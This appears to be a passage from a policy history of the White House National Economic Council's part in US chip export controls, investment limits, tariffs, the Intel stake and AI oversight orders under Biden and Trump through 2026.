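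Commerce identified the restricted AI chips by two measurements. One was a processing score, equal to the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16, or 4,992. The other was the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, which matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second, and the A100 met both conditions.

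Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes of data a second, so it was legal to sell. In October 2023 Commerce closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test that Rhodium Group's *All In* describes as computing power relative to the chip's physical size. Chips scoring as little as 1,600 needed a licence if they packed that power into a small enough area. Without this test, a company could have sold several small chips that together did the work of a banned one.

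Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. In December 2024 Commerce restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, along with more chipmaking equipment. In Biden's last week it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which divided countries into three groups and, as Fortune (2025) explained, limited the AI computing power that companies could ship to each. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining chips through other countries or using them there. Nvidia attacked it as a "regulatory morass".

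The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. It kept most of the earlier controls but later allowed sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200 to China.

### The dispute over where to draw the line

Officials broadly agreed that the United States needed some controls but disagreed about how far to go. Drawing on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the NSC and the departments of Defense, State and Energy favored stricter controls, while Commerce, the Trade Representative and especially Treasury wanted narrower ones.

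Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought China would catch up despite a chip ban. They believed China's reliance on American chips would give the United States influence in later AI negotiations, whereas a ban would push China to build its own industry. Security officials replied that China was already trying to replace American technology and that selling it chips would only help its military and hackers in the meantime. They also relied on research suggesting that China would find it very hard to make the equipment needed to produce chips. Biden sided with the NSC, though both sides could be partly right, since a ban can delay China's progress while giving it more reason to become independent.

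The cost to American companies was harder to judge. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. The company might have sold more without the controls. But AI developers elsewhere were competing for a limited supply of chips, so Nvidia could sell them many of the chips it couldn't sell to China.

The argument continued over the 2023 revision. Four former officials told The Wire China that debate over the new limit lasted months. According to one person, Raimondo's department proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and the other three departments refused. At the end of the term, some NSC officials wanted tighter limits on the chips that Nvidia had designed for China. The NSC could set the direction of policy but needed the commerce secretary to act, and Fortune reported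 that Raimondo declined to pursue the limits.

### The deputies who served both councils

The NEC does not appear on either side of the dispute in Carnegie's account. Its clearest connection to the controls was through the dual-hatted deputy for international economics. Daleep Singh, a former Treasury and New York Federal Reserve official, held the post from February 2021 until the spring of 2022. Mike Pyle succeeded him, and Singh returned in early 2024. Singh's speaker biography at Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, lists supply chains, innovation policy and economic statecraft among his responsibilities.

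Carnegie reports that the shared international economics staff worked with Chhabra and his colleague Chris McGuire to find the points in the chip supply chain where the United States could block China, and the laws it could use to do so. NEC-linked officials therefore contributed to the analysis behind the controls. Singh's and Pyle's own advice is not public, and the timing makes it harder to assign credit. Singh left after the NSC had completed its initial plan but before Commerce published the rules, and Pyle arrived after Biden had approved them.

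Singh's role in sanctions on Russia is much better known. The American Bazaar called him a key architect of them. In February 2022, the White House used a rule against Russia that it was also preparing to use against China. The rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

### Investment in Chinese technology

Export controls did not stop American investors from financing Chinese companies that were trying to develop their own chips and AI. From 2021 Sullivan and his staff pressed for an order to restrict such investment. Politico's *White House split delays plans for investment controls on China* reported in 2022 that Treasury and Commerce were resisting, arguing that American firms would lose business to European and Asian competitors that could still invest. A senior official denied there was an impasse, saying nobody had yet made a final decision.

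Treasury was in a strong position because it would have to write and enforce the rules. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, told Politico that Treasury had the expertise and available data while the NSC had neither. By December 2022 Treasury was trying to narrow the draft, according to Semafor's *China investment limits are dividing the Biden administration*. Companies and asset managers were meanwhile raising concerns with Paul Rosen, the Treasury official responsible for investment security.

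On 9 August 2023, Biden signed an order telling Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The main purpose was to withhold the technical and managerial help that often comes with American investment, since China had plenty of money of its own. Treasury's final rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, banned some investments and required investors to report others. Investors could not back a Chinese company developing an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they had to report investments involving models above 10²³. Lower limits applied to some models trained on biological data, and the rules banned investment in AI meant for military use however much computing was used to train it.

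The restrictions were narrower than the NSC's early proposals, which suggests that Treasury's resistance had some effect. The NEC's part is less clear, and no public account shows its director settling the dispute. Politico described a split between security and economic officials, but the economic officials it identified worked for Treasury and Commerce. The shared international economics staff was a natural place to coordinate the new policy because it oversaw the screening of foreign investment in the United States.

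The second Trump administration kept the programme. In February 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025) raised the possibility of extending it to biotechnology, aerospace and other fields. In December 2025 Congress wrote parts of the programme into law and added new requirements, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A later president therefore cannot end it just by revoking Biden's order.

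### The tariff on Chinese chips

Biden also inherited Trump's Section 301 tariffs. In 2021 Yellen wanted to lower them to help consumers, while the Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken wanted to keep them as leverage over China. Biden's political advisers thought the tariffs were popular, and he kept them. In May 2024, after a legally required review by Tai's office, he announced increases on about $18 billion of imports. The rate on semiconductors would rise from 25% to 50%, and the rate on electric vehicles to 100%.

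Brainard, who had become NEC director in February 2023, was one of the main defenders of the increases. She argued that China creates overcapacity by giving its manufacturers cheap land, cheap loans and direct subsidies. They build more factories than Chinese consumers can support and sell the surplus abroad at prices that unsubsidised companies cannot match. In her account, investors then become reluctant to finance factories elsewhere, and China ends up controlling so much of the industry that it can threaten to cut off supplies. Yellen made a similar case in Beijing in April 2024, arguing that China would need less investment in factories if its households consumed more (Fortune, 2024).

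Brainard believed the United States had already lost the solar industry in this way. As a Treasury official under Obama, she had argued unsuccessfully for using a special safeguard against Chinese imports before it expired in 2013. She told The Wire China that the NEC used a 70% rule under Biden. If China produced more than that share of the world's supply at any stage of a supply chain, the staff treated it as a warning that the United States needed other sources. She did not think tariffs alone could provide them. In *What Have We Learned from the Past 25 Years* (2025), she argued for combining tariffs on a few strategic industries with subsidies at home and controls on sensitive exports. The CHIPS Act supplied the subsidies for chips.

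Economists objected to the cost. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute estimated that Obama's tariffs on Chinese tyres had cost Americans $900,000 in higher prices for each job saved. When the interviewer put this figure to her, Brainard questioned whether prices had risen that much, saying that companies are good at finding suppliers in other countries. She added that the government should choose industries for their strategic importance. Her reply is a better argument for tariffs as a security measure than as a way to save jobs. If importers switch from China to Vietnam or Malaysia, the United States depends less on China but gains few factory jobs.

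The chip tariff also had a limited reach, because the 50% rate applies only to chips imported on their own, and most Chinese chips enter the United States inside finished goods such as appliances and computers. The administration recognised this problem, and in December 2024 Tai's office opened a separate investigation into China's older types of chips, including those inside other products. The 50% rate took effect on 1 January 2025, and Trump left it in place.

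It is uncertain how much Brainard influenced the tariff decision, but she has described how such questions reached Biden. Yellen had complained that the NEC held no full meetings where cabinet members debated Chinese economic issues in front of the president. Brainard largely agreed. She told The Wire China that she had asked for more economic meetings with Biden, but his staff had set the pattern of his meetings before she arrived and gave much more time to national security. On China, she and Sullivan held joint meetings for the cabinet, then sent Biden a joint recommendation without meeting him. This gave the NEC director an equal role in preparing the advice, but it also meant that Biden did not hear cabinet members debate the issues. Rubin had considered debate in front of the president an important part of the NEC's work.

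### Brainard and the AI order

Before joining the NEC, Brainard was a Federal Reserve governor and gave speeches in 2018 and 2021 on banks' use of AI. She worried that nobody might be able to explain how a complex model reached its conclusions, a practical problem for lenders because American law requires them to tell rejected applicants the reasons. She also warned that a model could learn discrimination from past decisions. In 2018 she gave the example of an employer whose experimental hiring software had learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges. She thought supervisors could begin with their existing rules on financial models and outside suppliers, and apply the most scrutiny where a mistake would do the most harm.

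Biden's main AI measure, Executive Order 14110, followed on 30 October 2023. It is best known for requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to Commerce, but it also had substantial economic provisions. It told agencies to promote competition in AI and to watch for companies using their control of chips, computing power or data to shut out rivals. It directed Commerce to help smaller companies benefit from its chip research programmes. It also encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias, which was similar to Brainard's earlier concern.

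Biden told the CEA to report on AI's effects on the labour market. He told the Labor Department to examine whether existing programmes could help workers who lost their jobs to AI, and to write principles for employers. The principles, published in May 2024, had no legal force. They advised employers to tell workers when AI was used to monitor or manage them, and to consult them about new systems.

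Elizabeth Kelly, a special assistant to the president at the NEC, worked on these parts of the order. When Commerce made her the first director of its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it credited her with leading the work on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Such announcements are likely to overstate a person's role, but this one is unusually specific, and it is the best evidence that the NEC helped write the order as well as endorsing it.

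After Biden signed the order, a new White House AI Council ran it instead of the NEC. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the council, and Brainard was one of more than twenty other members. The order assigned most of the tasks and deadlines to departments. Agencies had already completed many of the reports by the time Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

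### The Competition Council

The NEC had more formal authority over competition policy. In July 2021 Biden signed an order that set out 72 measures to increase competition across the economy and created the White House Competition Council to oversee them. The NEC director, first Deese and then Brainard, chaired the council. Its members included cabinet secretaries, and the chair could invite the heads of independent regulators.

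Tim Wu, a Columbia University law professor on the NEC staff, was the order's main author. Wu was known for coining the term "net neutrality", the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He had also argued in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that the government should return to breaking up or restraining dominant companies. His technology agenda at the White House included:

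- closer scrutiny of mergers by large internet platforms, especially when they bought young companies that might become competitors;
- rules on the collection of personal data;
- the restoration of net neutrality;
- a right for owners and independent shops to repair phones and other equipment.

Biden could direct his departments to act, but he could only encourage independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. The council's power therefore depended heavily on whom he appointed to them. Lina Khan, his choice to head the Federal Trade Commission, shared Wu's views and pursued much of the agenda. Courts later blocked some of that agenda. In January 2025, for example, a federal appeals court struck down the net neutrality rules that the Federal Communications Commission had restored in April 2024.

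Wu left in January 2023, as generative AI was becoming a major policy issue, so he worked more on internet platforms than on AI developers. The competition section of the AI order extended similar concerns to chips, data and computing power. Trump revoked the 2021 competition order in August 2025.

### Power and land for data centres

By 2024 AI companies were struggling to find places to run their chips. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and an Energy Department report projected that the share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A company needed a large site, a grid connection and enough new generation to supply the site. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) warned that environmental reviews and state and local permits could take years. If utilities met the new demand by burning more gas and coal, that would also threaten Biden's climate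 goals.

On 12 September 2024 Brainard, Sullivan, Reed and the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, met AI companies, data-centre operators and utilities at the White House. Afterwards the White House (2024) announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, led jointly by the NEC, the NSC and the deputy chief of staff's office. This was the NEC's clearest leadership role in Biden's AI policy. According to Data Center Dynamics' *White House to launch Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure*, the task force would help companies find opportunities, make sure agencies had enough resources, and give each company a single contact at each agency. In October the task force met power companies and grid operators to discuss how software could connect clean energy to the grid faster.

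The task force could coordinate federal agencies, but it had no power over the states and utilities that approve most power lines and set electricity rates. Building on federal land could avoid some of these obstacles. On 14 January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites that they could lease to AI developers. The developers would pay for the data centres and bring enough new clean power to supply them. The goal was to have the sites operating by the end of 2027.

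Biden left office six days later, before the departments had chosen any sites. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of building data centres on federal land, without the clean-energy requirement.

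## Kevin Hassett's council in the second Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

Kevin Hassett, an economist who had chaired the CEA from 2017 to 2019, became NEC director when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Other officials already had major roles in technology policy. Michael Kratsios ran OSTP, the venture capitalist David Sacks held a new post as special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick controlled chip subsidies and export licences. Hassett was a leading candidate to chair the Federal Reserve until Trump chose Kevin Warsh in January 2026. Trump said he had wanted to keep Hassett at the NEC, according to MEAWW's *Trump praises Hassett despite passing him over for Fed chair role*.

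### The council's place on paper

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for an AI action plan within 180 days. It made the science adviser, the AI and crypto adviser, and the national security adviser responsible for the plan, "in coordination with" the NEC director, the domestic policy adviser and the budget director. Hassett therefore had a right to take part but did not lead the work. The same three officials were to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and the NEC director had no stated role in that review. When the plan appeared in July, Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed its introduction.

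The NEC's formal role in chip policy also shrank. Under Biden, its director had co-chaired the steering council for the CHIPS Act. In March 2025, shortly after urging Congress to scrap the law, Trump signed *Executive Order 14255* (2025). It created an Investment Accelerator at the Commerce Department to help companies planning to invest more than $1 billion, and put the CHIPS office inside it. Lutnick was to coordinate with Hassett and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to set up the accelerator, but he alone would direct its staff. The order required the CHIPS office to negotiate "much better deals" than Biden's officials had.

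In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force was to consult four White House advisers, including the NEC director.

### The government buys into Intel

The best-known of the new deals was with Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. Trump said he had personally negotiated the deal with Tan, and Lutnick's department handled the terms.

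The government paid for the shares with money it had already awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Commerce had not yet paid out, and $3.2 billion came from a separate award to make secure chips for the military. Intel issued the shares at $20.47 each, roughly 17% below the market price that day. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with it on most questions. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business.

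Hassett's role was to explain the deal. On CNBC three days later, he called it a "down payment" on a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and predicted similar deals in other industries. He argued that earlier governments had given companies money and taxpayers had received nothing in return. The NEC had some standing on the subject because Trump had told Treasury and Commerce in February to plan such a fund in close coordination with the NEC's director. Hassett's prediction proved right in December, when Commerce agreed to put up to $150 million of CHIPS money into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in exchange for shares.

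Some of the sharpest objections to the Intel purchase came from Trump's own side. Senator Rand Paul called it a step toward socialism, and Larry Kudlow, who led the council in Trump's first term, said he was very uncomfortable with the idea. Lawyers questioned whether the CHIPS Act, which provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, allowed Commerce to take shares. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its sales abroad, where it earned about three-quarters of its revenue.

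The government also now owns part of one chipmaker while it subsidises, taxes and licenses that company's rivals. This makes Brian Deese's promise to let companies succeed or fail on merit even harder to keep.

The deal soon looked like a good investment. By the end of 2025, Intel's shares traded far above the price the government paid, which supports Hassett's point about taxpayers. The higher share price has little bearing on whether Intel will build the factories that the grants were for, since the new terms dropped the milestones.

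### Chips for China and a tariff to match

In April 2025 the administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit Biden's export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed to Trump, and in July the administration reversed the decision. In August Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from China in exchange and had settled for 15%. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Axios' *Trump's drag on corporate America* (2025) described Trump as acting like "chairman of all boards". The deal brought in nothing at first, because Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter.

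On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25%. Sacks had revived Janet Yellen's argument for keeping China dependent on American chips, and thought sales would also take business from Huawei. Opponents replied that charging Nvidia a fee would not make the chip less useful to China's military. The decision angered Republican China hawks. Semafor's *Nvidia snubbed from Trump China trip to avoid awkward conversations* reports that taking Huang on Trump's visit to Beijing risked inflaming the dispute, though Huang eventually boarded the president's plane.

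The revenue share was also legally vulnerable, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars fees for licence applications. A tariff could avoid both restrictions. Commerce had been investigating chip imports since April 2025 under Section 232, the national security tariff law. In August Trump had spoken of a 100% tariff, with exemptions for companies that built factories in the United States. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff that covered only a few advanced AI chips, including the H200.

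Trump exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and most other domestic uses, so the tariff fell mainly on chips bound for China. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, but Commerce's new export rule required an American laboratory to test the chips before Nvidia could ship them to China. They therefore entered the United States first, and the government collected its 25% as an import duty.

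Trump kept open the possibility of a broader chip tariff, which gave his negotiators something to bargain with. The next day Lutnick announced an agreement with Taiwan. A Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States could import chips equal to two and a half times the plant's planned capacity during construction without paying Section 232 duties. The CHIPS Act had subsidized companies to build plants, but under this arrangement they risked tariffs if they didn't build.

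Public accounts of these decisions focus on Trump, Huang and Lutnick. Hassett's known contribution was to defend the administration's approach, and this is best documented for Intel. He may have done more in private, but there is no public sign that, before Trump named his percentages, the NEC set out the options for him, as it is supposed to do.

### Hassett on jobs and productivity

Hassett spoke more about AI's effect on the economy, which was closer to his expertise. In November 2025 he told CNBC that the labour market might go through a "quiet time" because AI was making workers so productive that companies needed fewer new graduates. In February 2026 he told viewers not to panic over weak job figures, since slower population growth and fast productivity growth could explain them. He also believed that AI would let the economy grow quickly without inflation, leaving room for lower interest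 rates. Trump was demanding lower rates, and Hassett argued much of this while he was a candidate for the Federal Reserve.

The productivity figures at first supported Hassett. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of about 5% in the third quarter of 2025, well above its usual pace. But quarterly figures vary widely, and companies attributed little of the improvement to AI. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

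His remark about graduates has better support. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. But "quiet time" suggests a pause, and neither study shows that hiring will recover. The executives' survey also predates the more capable models of spring 2026, so it may understate later effects.

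By late 2026 Hassett was also answering fears of a crash. In a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026), he called the AI boom a very different situation from the dot-com bubble. His 1999 book with James Glassman, *Dow 36,000*, wrongly argued that shares were far too cheap, a few months before that bubble burst.

### An "FDA for AI"

Hassett made his most consequential statement on AI policy after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave only selected partners access. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*.

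On 6 May Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on such models. He wanted companies to release them only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", referring to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines before sale. He said the order would give everybody "a clear road map". The NEC was not running the government's response to Mythos, which Hassett credited in the same interview to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* quotes the interview at length.

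Testing an AI model before release could reveal a dangerous ability while there is still time to repair the software it threatens. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the renamed AI Safety Institute, had already completed 40 evaluations and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But those agreements were voluntary, and the centre had only about 30 staff. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug company seeks approval for stated uses, while people keep finding new uses for a general AI model after its release.

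Two influential people objected to Hassett's remarks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played them down within the administration. Sacks, who had left his government post in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Fox Business that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American systems instead of holding back American companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group, objected on political grounds that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand favours, including control over what a model may tell its users.

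The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May left out Hassett's licensing idea. It asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. Participation was voluntary, and a clause stated that the order did not create a licensing requirement. Sacks still worried that the reviews would eventually become mandatory. Trump cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites newspaper reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to the president since the previous evening. Görgen, a critic of the whole process, identifies Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross as the order's main backers. Wiles had resisted Hassett's licensing idea but, on this account, supported a voluntary scheme.

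Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) shortened the period of government access to at most 30 days before a model's release to outside "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security were to design the framework, consulting the chief of staff's office, the science adviser and Commerce. The order kept the clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not mention the NEC director.

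CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the leading developers already let Commerce test their models. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, thought it was too weak, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more hopeful, pointing out that any future licensing system would need a government test for dangerous abilities.

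### Licensing without a licence

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw both. They returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

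Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing. He reasoned that a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's product cannot treat the next request as optional. The center is close to the Democrats, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a research group friendlier to Trump's technology policy, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

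The administration can answer that the order disclaims licensing, that OpenAI agreed to the request, and that Commerce used a power it already had. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company that needs the government's consent to launch is in much the same position whatever the consent is called. It also lacks protections that a drug company has, such as published standards and a decision it can challenge in court. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Hassett had proposed approval before release together with a clear road map. By the autumn, companies faced something close to required approval but had no clear road map.

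### October to December 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that it has four leaders and that Trump did not say what powers it would have. The group has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities. Ruberry also lists the vice president, the defense secretary, Treasury Secretary Bessent, and Sacks as members. Hassett is not on that list, which may be incomplete, but Bessent's selection gave Treasury the economic seat that the NEC might have expected.

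Ten days after the November midterm elections, Semafor reported that Hassett would leave within weeks and had been asking about jobs outside the administration. The possible successors included Bessent and his counsellor, David Zervos, according to The Straits Times' *Kevin Hassett expected to leave Trump administration, report says* (2026). Hassett told CNBC the report was "not true", and a White House official also denied it. He was still director on 29 November, when he appeared on two television programmes to defend Trump's intervention at Nvidia.

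Huang had resigned earlier that month after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Hassett played down the security risk, as PBS News' *Top Trump economic adviser downplays security risk of Huang affair* (2026) reports. He called the reinstatement a "private-sector decision" and said the White House had only made sure the board had correct information. Trump had already given CNBC a different account. Yemi, in *Trump’s big mouth just blew up his White House’s cover story*, quotes him as saying of the board, "I convinced 'em", and "I made the deal". Trump often exaggerates his own role in events, but he was describing conversations he had taken part in, and Hassett did not claim to have been involved in them.
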